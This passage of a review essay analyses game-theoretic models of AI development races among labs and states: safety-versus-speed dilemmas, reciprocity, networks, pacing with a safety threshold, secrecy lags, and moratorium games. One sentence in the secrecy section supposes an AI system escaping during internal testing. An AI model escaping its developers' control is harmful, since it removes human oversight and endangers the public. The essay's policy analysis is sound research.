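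So the simple form of regulation built into the baseline can't work when the prize is near, because the penalty for being caught is tiny compared with the prize. Monitoring could still be useful in a short race if the penalty were larger. If a team lost the prize after being caught once, a detection probability of just 1% per round would take the prize away in 49% of races lasting 67 rounds, which is how long an UNSAFE team needs for 100 steps.

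### Why reciprocity fails in a short race

Tit for tat works in ordinary repeated games because it loses to a cheater only in the first round. In the race, that round decides who wins. AU moves 1.5 steps and CS moves one. CS then gives up its precautions and plays UNSAFE too, but both now move equally fast, so AU stays half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. With W = 100 and no detection, this retaliation barely lowers AU's average payoff per round, from 152.4 against AS to 152.0 against CS, before disaster risk. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, a follow-up by the same group, confirmed that adding a conditional strategy didn't improve safety in the near-prize race.

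As in the one-shot model, this result depends on a tiny lead, here half a step, being enough to win. If the teams moved in whole rounds, AU would have completed 99 steps after round 66 and CS 98.5, so both would reach 100 in round 67 and split the prize under the model's rule for ties. AU could no longer profit from its head start, and CS would be risk-dominant against AU whenever p_r exceeded 1 − 1/s, even if CS bore the same disaster risk as AU after turning UNSAFE. The dilemma zone between these two strategies would disappear.

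The threshold also depends on the runner-up getting nothing. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, notes that existing models largely assume winner-takes-all races, but that shared safety benchmarks, joint testing or an agreement to share extraordinary profits could make AI development less like an arms race. If the runner-up kept a quarter of the prize, SAFE would be risk-dominant above a risk of 0.60 instead of 0.78 at s = 1.5. If the two teams always shared the prize equally, the dilemma zone would disappear.

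Han and colleagues left out an important strategy, which a team can use to cheat once and then behave well. Fernández Domingos and Han added it in 2026 as Conditionally Antisocial Safe (CAS), which plays UNSAFE in the first round and then copies its rival. Their game uses the same market income with no detection, lasts nine rounds on average and gives the prize to whoever is ahead at the end. They also had people play it.

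Against AS, a CAS team takes a half-step lead and then is SAFE for the rest of the race. In a nine-round race, it wins the whole prize but bears only a ninth of the maximum risk, so even when that maximum is 90%, its chance of losing everything is 10%. AS can therefore be exploited at any level of risk. CS cannot, because it retaliates in the second round. CAS then retaliates in the third, and the two continue to alternate, so each is UNSAFE about half the time.

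With fairly strong selection, AU did best in this model at a maximum risk of 10%, CAS at 60% and CS at 90%. Two CAS teams are UNSAFE in every round, exactly like two AU teams, so the change from AU to CAS matters less than the change to CS. At 90%, CS was the only equilibrium. Reciprocity can't stop a team that is willing to be UNSAFE throughout, but when the risk is high enough to deter such teams, reciprocity protects careful teams from those that would cheat only once.

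### A distant prize, where the dilemma reverses

If W is a million, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round and market income decides the outcome. Two SAFE teams get b/2 − c each. Two UNSAFE teams get (1 − p_r)(1 − p_fo²)b/2 each. All-SAFE therefore pays better when

p_r > 1 − (b − 2c) / (b(1 − p_fo²)).

CS is risk-dominant against AU at exactly half this level of risk, because it loses to AU in only one round out of a very large number. AS has no such protection and depends on detection. With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, the thresholds are:

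| Detection probability | All-SAFE pays better above | CS is risk-dominant above | AS is risk-dominant above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | Any risk |

Between the CS threshold and the all-SAFE threshold, SAFE behaviour spreads although the teams would earn more if all were UNSAFE. Suppose the detection probability is 0.5 and the disaster risk is 0.2. Against a SAFE rival, a team gets 1 if it is SAFE and 0.96 if it is UNSAFE. Against an UNSAFE rival, it gets 1.8 if it is SAFE, because it often has the market to itself, and 1.2 if it is UNSAFE. SAFE is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, even though two UNSAFE teams would each get more than two SAFE teams. This reverses the near-prize dilemma, and Han and colleagues conclude that policymakers should encourage risk-taking here, for instance by monitoring less.

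One good reason to doubt this advice is that two UNSAFE teams are better off only because they save the cost of precautions, which is half of a team's income under the chosen numbers. Han and colleagues describe the gain as "speedy innovation", but faster innovation contributes nothing to it, because the prize is negligible, the market pays the same b per round however fast the teams move, and s doesn't appear in the all-SAFE threshold. With no detection, that threshold is 2c/b, so it would drop from 0.50 to 0.10 if precautions cost a tenth of income instead of half.

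Another reason is that the preprint's payoff table lets CS keep everything it earns against AU, although CS is UNSAFE in every round but the first and should bear almost the full disaster risk under the rule stated earlier. If it did, its threshold would double and coincide with the all-SAFE threshold, and the reversed dilemma would vanish when there is no detection. The race length at which reciprocity starts to help would also change. At a disaster risk of 0.6 and a detection probability of 0.1, CS is risk-dominant against AU in races longer than about 2,900 steps according to the published table, but only in races longer than about 19,000 steps if it bears the risk. The exemption makes sense if a disaster can strike only the winner, because CS always finishes just behind AU. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* describes the risk this way.

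Detection matters a great deal when the prize is distant. With p_fo at 0.5, AS is risk-dominant at every level of disaster risk, but this baseline already includes a system that exposes careless teams half the time and customers who then refuse to buy from them. Without this detection, AS is risk-dominant only above a disaster risk of 0.64, so the baseline result doesn't show that long races need no regulation.

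### More teams and shared disasters

With N teams in each race and a near prize, the lower threshold stays at 1 − 1/s, while SAFE is risk-dominant only when

p_r > 1 − 1/(N·H_N·s), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

At s = 1.5, this is 0.78 for two teams, 0.88 for three, 0.94 for five and 0.98 for ten. SAFE teams win the prize only if nobody in their race is UNSAFE, which becomes less likely as the number of teams grows. The compliance zone therefore shrinks to almost nothing, and the dilemma zone takes its place.

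With a distant prize, additional teams make all-UNSAFE look better for the group. With b = 6, c = 1 and no detection, the all-SAFE threshold rises from 0.33 for two teams to 0.83 for five. It rises because the model assumes a fixed market size while every new team pays the full cost of precautions, so five SAFE teams spend five of the market's six units on safety. If each new team brought in new customers, the threshold wouldn't have to rise.

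In the supplement to their preprint, Han and colleagues also test a version in which a SAFE team loses a share γ of its payoff if its UNSAFE rival has a disaster. When the prize is near, this changes almost nothing, because the SAFE team has already lost the prize and has little left to lose. When the prize is distant, the shared risk makes SAFE less attractive, so UNSAFE spreads more easily. This shrinks the reversed dilemma zone, which Han and colleagues count as an improvement in social welfare.

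The abstract describes the results as robust to "collective rather than individual setbacks", but the paper tests only harm that passes from an UNSAFE team to a SAFE one. When both teams are UNSAFE, each still loses its payoff with probability p_r, as if its rival's disaster didn't affect it or both always had the same disaster. If the two teams instead had disasters independently and either disaster destroyed both payoffs, two UNSAFE teams would keep their winnings with probability (1 − p_r)². In the near-prize race, the innovation zone would then end at a risk of 1 − 1/√s, or 0.18 instead of 0.33.

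### Whose welfare, and over what time

Han and colleagues want AI development to benefit both developers and "interested users in society", but they measure social welfare as the average payoff of the racing teams. Even in the supplement, the only victims of a shared disaster are other racers. Harm to outsiders is easy to add. Suppose that a disaster costs outsiders h for each team in the race, in units of what a SAFE team earns with a near prize. All-SAFE is then better for society when

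p_r > (s − 1)/(s + h).

At s = 1.5, the innovation zone ends at a risk of 0.33 if outsiders lose nothing (h = 0), at 0.20 if h is 1, at 0.04 if h is 10 and at 0.005 if h is 100. Benefits to outsiders from the new technology would offset some of this reduction. Harm to outsiders doesn't change the teams' own payoffs, so the threshold at which SAFE spreads stays at 0.78, and the dilemma zone grows by as much as the innovation zone shrinks. The warning against regulating low-risk races therefore holds only if the possible damage to others is small compared with what the teams earn.

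The innovation zone also depends on averaging payoffs per round. Two UNSAFE teams split the same prize as two SAFE teams, and they score higher only because they finish in fewer rounds. This treats them as if they could begin another equally valuable race the moment they finished. If the prize exists only once and nobody minds waiting for it, two UNSAFE teams get B/2 each with a risk of losing it, two SAFE teams get B/2 each for certain, and there is no innovation zone. SAFE would then be risk-dominant above a risk of 0.67, and everything below that would be the dilemma zone.

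Most real cases lie between these extremes, because getting a useful technology earlier is worth something. If SAFE development took ten years and UNSAFE development took two thirds of that, the innovation zone would end at a risk of 0.15 at a discount rate of 5% a year. Anyone using the model to argue against regulation would therefore need to know how much earlier arrival is worth, as well as s and p_r.

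### Unequal teams on a network

In the models so far, every team is equally likely to race any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues put the teams on networks in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. Each team races and copies only its neighbours. Its success is the sum of its payoffs from all its races, so teams with many neighbours can earn much more. The simulations included only AS and AU.

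On a square grid, the results were almost the same as in the fully mixed population, whether each team had four neighbours or eight. The scale-free networks had 1,000 teams with four neighbours on average, but most teams had only a few and a few hubs had very many. On these networks, UNSAFE was much rarer in the near-prize dilemma zone, and rarer still when a team's neighbours tended to be neighbours of each other. The improvement was largest towards the upper end of the zone, and the network didn't help at low risks within it. With a distant prize, the hubs promoted UNSAFE, usually where it gave the group a higher payoff but occasionally where it didn't.

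Hubs have this effect because they race more neighbours and so get high total payoffs, which lead smaller teams to copy them. In an example with a disaster risk of 0.6, a SAFE team gets 1 against a SAFE rival and 0 against an UNSAFE one. A SAFE hub with 40 neighbours, half of them SAFE, gets 20 in total. An UNSAFE team with two neighbours gets at most 2.4, so it copies the hub, even though the hub averages only 0.5 per race. Small teams also copy UNSAFE hubs, but SAFE hubs do better over time. As neighbours copy the hub, a SAFE hub's payoff per race rises towards 1, while an UNSAFE hub's falls towards 0.6.

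Cimpeanu and colleagues found that this advantage largely disappears when they divide each team's payoff by its number of neighbours. This is a serious limitation because a large company may earn more than a small one by selling in more markets, and copying its safety policy won't give the small company those markets. If companies judge a policy by what it earns per market, the network offers little protection. Cimpeanu and colleagues still suggest increasing the diversity of connections among developers to ease the race, but leave how to do so to further research.

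They also tested the effect of safety zealots, teams that are SAFE no matter what. With a near prize and a disaster risk of 0.5, turning the best-connected teams into zealots one after another sharply reduced UNSAFE behaviour among the rest, and the effect levelled off after the hubs had changed. At a risk of 0.1, where UNSAFE behaviour gives the group a higher payoff, the same zealots reduced it only gradually. With a distant prize, a single zealot in the largest hub made all 1,000 teams SAFE in most runs, including cases where being UNSAFE would have given them a higher payoff.

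Persuading only a few of the hubs didn't achieve the same result in the near-prize race. When Cimpeanu and colleagues made a random 10% of the hubs SAFE, neither speeding them up nor giving them an enormous subsidy helped much. Zealots also had very little effect in a fully mixed population. That case may be more relevant to frontier AI, where a handful of developers all compete with one another and so each has the same number of rivals.

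## Recent equilibrium models of racing firms and states

Most of the race models that economists and political scientists published in 2025 and 2026 return to players who work out their best choice instead of copying others. The 2013 model also had such players, but it assumed that somebody would finish the race. Several of the newer models address whether the players would prefer that nobody finish, and why they might race even then.

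### How more firms make a race more dangerous

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. When more firms share the same pool of resources, more of it goes into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firms only below a critical market size. Above that size the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway.

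A simplified model, not the one in their paper, illustrates how a critical number of firms can arise. N firms split the pool of resources equally, and each puts a fraction a of its resources into speed. The more a firm puts into speed, the more likely it is to reach AGI in any given year. If it gets there first, the probability of doom is a. A firm receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if another firm wins safely, and −d if doom occurs, whoever caused it. V is the value of the whole race to one firm.

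Suppose that a firm moves a little more money into speed. For each unit of extra speed, it gains a chance of winning now, which is worth 1 − a − da, but it gives up V, because a win ends the race. Its AI also becomes more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs a(1 + d). At the equilibrium, the gain equals the cost:

1 − a − da − V = a(1 + d), so a = (1 − V) / (2(1 + d)).

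A firm with good prospects is therefore more careful, since it has less reason to gamble on ending the race now. When AGI arrives, each firm has a 1/N chance of being the winner, so the arrival is worth (1 − a)/N − da to it. Additional firms lower this value, which lowers V and raises a. At the critical number, both the value of AGI and V are zero. Setting V to zero gives a = 1/(2(1 + d)), and the value of AGI is then zero when

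N = 2 + 1/d.

The critical number is three if doom is as bad as winning is good (d = 1), and 2.1 if doom is ten times as bad, so three firms are too many in the second case. The next table uses d = 1, a discount rate of 5% a year, and a pool that would produce AGI in two years on average if all of it went into speed.

| Firms | Share spent on speed, and risk of doom | Average wait for AGI | Value of AGI to each firm when it arrives |
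|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 13.8 years | +0.71 |
| 2 | 22% | 9.0 years | +0.17 |
| 3 | 25% | 8.0 years | 0 |
| 5 | 27% | 7.3 years | −0.13 |
| 10 | 29% | 6.9 years | −0.22 |

With five firms, each expects −0.09 at the start of the race. A firm that stopped while the other four carried on would expect −0.19, because it would still face their risk but have no chance of the prize. Dziuda gave the same explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), saying that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. If a rule held all five to spending 6% on speed, each would expect +0.05. A firm can therefore want regulation for selfish reasons, and Bueno de Mesquita thinks this may explain why some AI companies ask for it.

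Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but lowers the risk of doom when the number of firms is below the critical number and raises it when the number is above. In their illustration, doubling the resources of two firms lowers the risk from 22.1% to 21.4%, because an earlier AGI improves the firms' prospects and gives them more to protect. Doubling the resources of five firms raises the risk from 27.3% to 27.8%. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with very few firms, although the effect is small with these numbers.

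The assumption of a fixed pool also matters, because a new laboratory usually brings new investors and so enlarges the pool as well as dividing it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which calibrates a race among three laboratories, each laboratory also races harder when others join.

The models differ more on whether a larger catastrophe deters racing. In the illustration it does, as firms at the critical number spend 25% on speed if d is 1 and under 5% if d is 10. But in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players choose when to deploy AGI, and the catastrophe appears in every player's payoff whoever deploys first. It cancels out when a player compares deploying now with letting a rival go first, so even an enormous catastrophe doesn't slow the race. The results differ because firms in the illustration can make their own AI safer, while players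 in the 2025 paper can only affect who triggers the catastrophe.

### Keeping pace with safety

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose their speed at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing), with no finish line or final prize. A safety threshold, which represents, for example, the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared, rises at a fixed speed g below one. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities are at or below the threshold. If either firm goes above it, both face a hazard, which is the rate at which a disaster occurs given that none has yet. The hazard may grow with the distance above the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

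Until then, racing raises a firm's own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. In one of the paper's numerical examples, converted here to yearly rates, α = 6%, β = 3%, g = ½ and the discount rate is 9%. Both firms start level and exactly on the threshold.

If both firms race, their profits grow by 3% a year (6% from their own progress minus 3% from the rival's), but they face the hazard. If both pace, advancing exactly as fast as the threshold, their profits grow by 1.5% a year and they face no hazard. Racing together therefore pays better only if the hazard is below 1.5% a year. In that case pacing can't last, because either firm can race alone and be sure of getting at least what it would if both raced.

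A firm whose rival will race regardless has a different calculation to make. By slowing down to the speed of the threshold, it gives up half of its own 6% growth, and it can't do anything about the growth that its rival takes away. Slowing down alone therefore costs 3% a year, and a firm in the lead will do it only to avoid a hazard greater than that. The two cutoffs give three cases:

| Hazard | In the example | Equilibrium |
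|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 1.5% a year | Only racing |
| Between the cutoffs | 1.5% to 3% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 3% a year | Only pacing |

If the hazard grows with distance, the cutoffs apply to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the growing hazard. The equilibria are Markov perfect, so each firm's choice depends only on the current capabilities and threshold and is its best choice from any position. In the middle case, firms that remember the past can also pace by threatening to race forever after any violation, but this threat doesn't change the lower cutoff.

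In the middle case, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose the effective hazard is 2.7% a year and one firm is on the threshold while the other is about three years of racing behind. If the leader races, its expected payoff equals 11.5 years of its current profits. If it paces, the follower catches up in just under seven years. The leader's payoff is then 12.3 if both firms pace from that point on, and 11.3 if the follower keeps racing. The leader should therefore pace only if it expects the follower to pace after catching up.

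Firms can also race for so long that pacing is no longer worthwhile. If they are level but above the threshold, pacing requires them to pause until safety catches up, and they remain in danger while they wait. With a constant hazard of 2.7% a year, they will wait up to about four years. If they have raced beyond the threshold for more than four years, they do better to keep racing forever. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, which makes pacing easier, but if the hazard rises steadily with distance, even very fast progress doesn't remove the racing equilibrium.

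Even the low hazards at which firms only race can add up to a large risk over time. At a hazard of 1% a year, two racing firms have a 63% chance of a disaster within a century. They accept this risk because they discount future profits heavily and care only about profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about losses to society.

### Why secrecy hurts here and helps in a one-shot race

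To study hidden capabilities, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new model stays inside the company for a fixed time before it is released and the rival can see it. A firm that breaks the pace can therefore build a lead before the other responds. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, it survives only if the lag is short enough.

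With the same yearly rates and a constant hazard, the formula gives a longest tolerable lag of about 1.4 years at a hazard of 1.65% a year, 6.6 years at 2.1% and 20 years at 2.7%. A few months of secrecy would therefore matter only very near the lower cutoff. But if profits, discounting and hazard all moved ten times as fast, each lag would be ten times shorter, and a model kept in-house for half a year could undo an agreement over a wide range of hazards. The formula also assumes that an internal model is harmless until its release. A system that could escape during testing would also be dangerous during the lag, when the rival couldn't see it.

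In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied a harsher version in which a firm that stops can never restart and the danger ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees the other's moves immediately, both stop within a limit that the paper derives from profits and risk. If news of a stop travels very slowly, racing until disaster is an equilibrium, because a firm has little reason to stop as an example to a rival that won't see it. Faster news can also do harm, because it lets a firm wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. When each firm has some doubt about whether its rival would ever stop, this temptation can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop immediately, though still faster news restores it.

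This is compatible with the one-shot finding that information can increase danger. In the one-shot model, the information is about how close a rival is, and each side chooses only once, so nobody can respond to what the other does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firms already know where they started, and secrecy prevents them from seeing whether a rival has kept to the agreed pace. Without that knowledge, a threat to resume racing does not deter firms from breaking the agreement.

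Whether the race has a finish line also matters. Without one, a small lead earns only slightly more, so level firms can keep the same pace without either giving up an advantage. A decisive one-shot race, by contrast, is most dangerous when the teams know they are level. Openness between laboratories is therefore more likely to help while rivals still have time to respond, and more likely to do harm close to a decisive finish. An inspector could in principle provide some of the benefits of both openness and secrecy by confirming that a laboratory has kept to a limit without revealing its progress. This would work only if rivals didn't know each other's starting points, because otherwise they could infer that progress from the limit.

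### Which game do states play?

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Most of the argument about states, however, uses games in which each state chooses to pause or race. The type of game depends on how each state ranks four outcomes: both pause, both race, it races alone, or it pauses alone.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, derives the ranking from a few numbers. Two equally capable states can each build a superintelligence. The winner of a safe race gains, say, 1 at the loser's expense. If the winner loses control of its superintelligence, both states suffer doom, which has a payoff of -3 for each in the examples below. If neither builds one, both get 0. Each number in the tables is the expected payoff to the state whose choice is on the left.

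At a doom risk of 10%, the race is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0 | −1.2 |
| State races | 0.6 | −0.3 |

Each side ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as racing alone, both pausing, both racing, and pausing alone. Racing is better whatever the rival does, as in the two-team race at a disaster risk of 0.6, so a treaty to pause would need penalties.

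At a doom risk of 50%, the race is a stag hunt, which some writers call a trust dilemma:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0 | −2 |
| State races | −1 | −1.5 |

Each state now ranks both pausing first, ahead of racing alone. As in the two-team race at a risk of 0.9, there are two equilibria, and a treaty would need no penalties as long as each state was confident that the other was complying.

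Other assumptions produce neither game. Suppose that losing costs only 0.2, because the loser can still use most of the winner's technology, and that the doom risk is 5%. Both states then prefer racing together to pausing together, which game theorists call deadlock. There is nothing for a treaty to fix:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0 | −0.34 |
| State races | 0.8 | 0.23 |

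The opposite case is harmony, in which pausing is better whatever the rival does. It can arise if the loser's system is also dangerous. If both states lose 1 in a safe defeat again, and each system that anyone builds has its own 50% chance of causing doom, two racers face a 75% risk:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0 | −2 |
| State races | −1 | −2.25 |

In the two games where only the winner's system is dangerous and losing costs 1, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the risk of doom exceeds w/(w + d), where w is the gain from winning and d is the cost of doom. This threshold is 25% in these games, and would be 10% if doom were nine times as bad as winning is good. The formula doesn't include the cost of losing to the rival, so raising that cost can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

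Fear of defeat does make it harder for both states to pause in a stag hunt, though, and the blog post's conclusion that a treaty is feasible tends to hide this. With these payoffs and a doom risk of 30%, a state should pause only if it is at least 78% sure that its rival will too. At a risk of 50%, it needs to be at least 33% sure. Just above the risk at which the game becomes a stag hunt, such as at 26%, each state would have to be almost certain, so the two would act much as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. The worse a defeat would be for them, the more confidence they would need.

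RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a fairly pessimistic model. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI, whatever they choose. Their choices depend on whether they believe being first is worth the added danger of acceleration. If they do, both are likely to accelerate, and they can get stuck even though both would gain by slowing down together. If they believe the danger outweighs the benefit, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Despite the paper's title, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only at some levels of risk. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also for RAND, similarly found that adding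 cumulative existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma under the racers' own assumptions. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a race increases the risk of war between great powers as well as the risk of losing control of AI. A state that is about to lose the race permanently may attack before it does. The risk of war makes racing less valuable even to a state that is sure it can control its AI, so a stag hunt can arise at a lower doom risk than in the tables.

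*Against Racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes a different objection. It presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then disputes it, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race. A payoff table compares a state's two choices while holding its rival's choice fixed. If the rival instead copies the state, then in the prisoner's dilemma above the state gets 0 by pausing and −0.3 by racing, so pausing is better. The argument needs a rival that can see what the state is doing and is willing to copy it, so it is strongest in a long race and fails when a state can finish in secret.

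### Can a moratorium be in a state's own interest?

Roussel, Dung and five colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that it can. Their model has two states, which may differ in capability. Each chooses a safety level s, which is 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races, so a racing winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Racing also adds 0.15 to a state's score. If no catastrophe occurs, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W. A catastrophe costs both states C, which can be larger than 1. The outcome depends partly on luck, represented by the technological uncertainty parameter σ, which is the inverse of the decisiveness m in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

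Let p be the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. If the rival pauses, a state prefers to pause as well when

C ≥ (W/(1 − s)) · (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) · p − 1.

If the rival races, the state prefers to pause when

C ≥ (sW/(1 − s)) · (e^((1 − s)/σ) − 1) · p − 1.

Both conditions are easier for a frontrunner to meet, since its rival's p is low. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, they give these results for the cost of a catastrophe, C:

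| | Both race | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level rivals | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Roussel and colleagues call the four outcomes preemption, trust, subversion and safe harmony. Level rivals can agree to pause at a fairly low C, but only if they trust each other. With a clear leader, a laggard whose fear of catastrophe is only moderate will race to catch up while the leader pauses. Once C is above 3.6, both pause even without trust. More luck lowers the C needed for a pause. At σ = 0.2, level rivals need a C of only 0.8 to pause with trust and 2.2 to pause without it.

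These thresholds are low partly because, in the model, one state still develops superintelligence under a mutual moratorium and always does so safely, so two evenly matched rivals each expect half the prize at no risk. The thresholds are higher if nobody builds superintelligence during a moratorium and a state that breaks it is certain to win. Under those assumptions, a state will keep to a mutual moratorium only if C exceeds 5.7 when it regards a world without superintelligence as no better than losing, or 2.3 when it puts that world halfway between winning and losing. A moratorium can still be in a state's interest, but the state has to fear a catastrophe more than the paper's figure of 1.6 implies.

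The 15% figure is shaky too. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which researchers estimated how likely AI is to turn out very badly, but the model needs an estimate of how much more likely a catastrophe becomes if states race. The result is less sensitive to this number than one might expect, because it also sets how much speed a state gains by racing. At a risk of 5%, level rivals need a C of 2.9 for a pause based on trust, less than twice the C they need at 15%.

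The paper cites opinion polls, open letters, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and the founding of AI safety institutes as evidence that governments may be getting closer to the thresholds. These show that concern grew, but it can grow a great deal without reaching a particular C, and a government can found a safety institute and still keep racing.

### The gap between leader and laggard

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) considers a trade in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research. A moratorium, by contrast, offers the laggard only safety. In the model, two states build up knowledge over time, can respond to each other, and may harm each other through technologies with unintended effects. The first to reach transformative AI gains a lot, and the other loses.

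The gap between the leader and the laggard determines whether they can avoid a race. If ordinary advances in AI bring little benefit, the leader can persuade the laggard to stay out when the laggard is far enough behind. If those advances are valuable and the stakes of coming first are high, the laggard has to be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. In some conditions the gap must be neither too large nor too small, presumably because a laggard that is almost level has too good a chance of winning to give it up in a deal.

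Paying the laggard to stop racing doesn't work as well as sharing knowledge with it. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once it is too far ahead for the laggard to catch up, and the laggard knows this from the start. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats, so both have a reason to keep the deal. Stafford and Trager found that such deals could work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

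Similarly, the leader in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets its rival catch up because the rival will then pace. Both models therefore suggest that export controls or secrecy meant to widen a lead could remove a reason for restraint. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a wide lead can be good or bad, depending on how much the laggard fears a catastrophe. None of the three models supports getting far ahead first and being careful later, unless the laggard is too far behind to matter or too frightened to race.

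### What measurement could settle

Part of the disagreement is about which policy the players are considering. If everyone holds back in RAND's model, somebody still develops AGI, but at lower risk. In the moratorium model, somebody develops superintelligence with no risk, and in the blog post, nobody builds anything. An agreement to slow down and a ban are different proposals, so we can't determine by measurement which assumption is correct.

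Other assumptions are about checkable facts. Sales data around the release of new models could show how much a company gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, which are α and β in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Companies could report the lag between finishing training a model and releasing it, how much computing power goes to safety, and how many months their precautions add. How often runners-up have overtaken leaders would give a rough idea of how decisive a small lead is.

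The hazard is much harder to measure, because nobody can estimate the frequency of a catastrophe that has never happened. The three cases in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also depend on comparing the speed of safety research with the speed of capabilities progress, and there is no common scale for doing so. An estimate wouldn't need to be precise, only to show which side of a cutoff the true value is on, but experts who differ by a factor of ten will often disagree about that.

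The players' own preferences seem easier to find out, but asking whether they would support a pause by everyone doesn't distinguish the two main games. *Racing to Ruin* opens with an exchange at Davos in January 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would sincerely say the same, because it also prefers everyone pausing to everyone racing. The games differ in what a player would do after its rivals had verifiably stopped. Amodei's next remark, that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get, fits a player who expects somebody to cheat.

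## What incentives do once the baseline is known

Suppose a regulator can't make careless teams careful but can slow them down, for instance by limiting how much computing power they buy. In the near-prize evolutionary race, say this cuts the speed advantage s from 1.5 to 1.2 and leaves the disaster risk unchanged.

In units of B/(2W), each team gets 1 if everyone is SAFE and s(1 − p_r) if everyone is UNSAFE, so the teams do better all SAFE when the risk p_r is above 1 − 1/s. The rule lowers this threshold from 0.33 to 0.17. It also lowers the risk above which SAFE spreads, 1 − 1/(3s), from 0.78 to 0.72. The next table is calculated from these published thresholds, not simulated.

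| Disaster risk | Payoff per team before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 (SAFE) | 1 (SAFE) | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 (UNSAFE) | 1 (SAFE) | +0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 (UNSAFE) | 0.60 (UNSAFE) | −0.15 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 (UNSAFE) | 0.96 (UNSAFE) | −0.24 |

At a risk of 0.9, the teams are SAFE even without the rule, so it doesn't slow them down. At 0.75, which is below the old upper threshold but above the new one, the teams switch to SAFE. At 0.5, they stay UNSAFE and run the same risk as before, but take 83 rounds instead of 67 to finish a race of 100 steps.

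The teams also stay UNSAFE at 0.2 and lose a fifth of their payoff, but here the rule creates a dilemma. Before the rule, the teams were better off UNSAFE (1.2 against 1). Now they would be better off SAFE (1 against 0.96) but still don't choose it. A regulator who first studied the race after the rule came in would find a dilemma and might ask for a stricter rule, without knowing that the first one had caused the problem.

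Even at a risk of 0.75, too small a cut in s can be worse than no cut. SAFE spreads only once s falls below 1.33, so a cut to 1.4 only lowers the payoff from 0.375 to 0.35. At a risk of 0.5, no cut is enough if it leaves UNSAFE teams any lead, because the upper threshold never drops below 0.67. Removing the lead completely works, because an UNSAFE team then ties with a SAFE one and gains nothing from the risk it took.

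The table is less robust than it looks, partly because it averages payoffs per round. If teams didn't mind waiting for the prize, the rule would have no effect at any of the four risks.

The gain at 0.75 appears only in the very long run. With a detection probability of 0.5, β at 0.1 and 100 teams, SAFE has the higher payoff after the rule only once 41 teams are SAFE, compared with 58 before it. A single SAFE team in an UNSAFE population has about one chance in 12 trillion of converting the rest. In practice, the rule would make a coordinated switch easier, but somebody would still have to organise it.

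### Sanctions and rewards between teams

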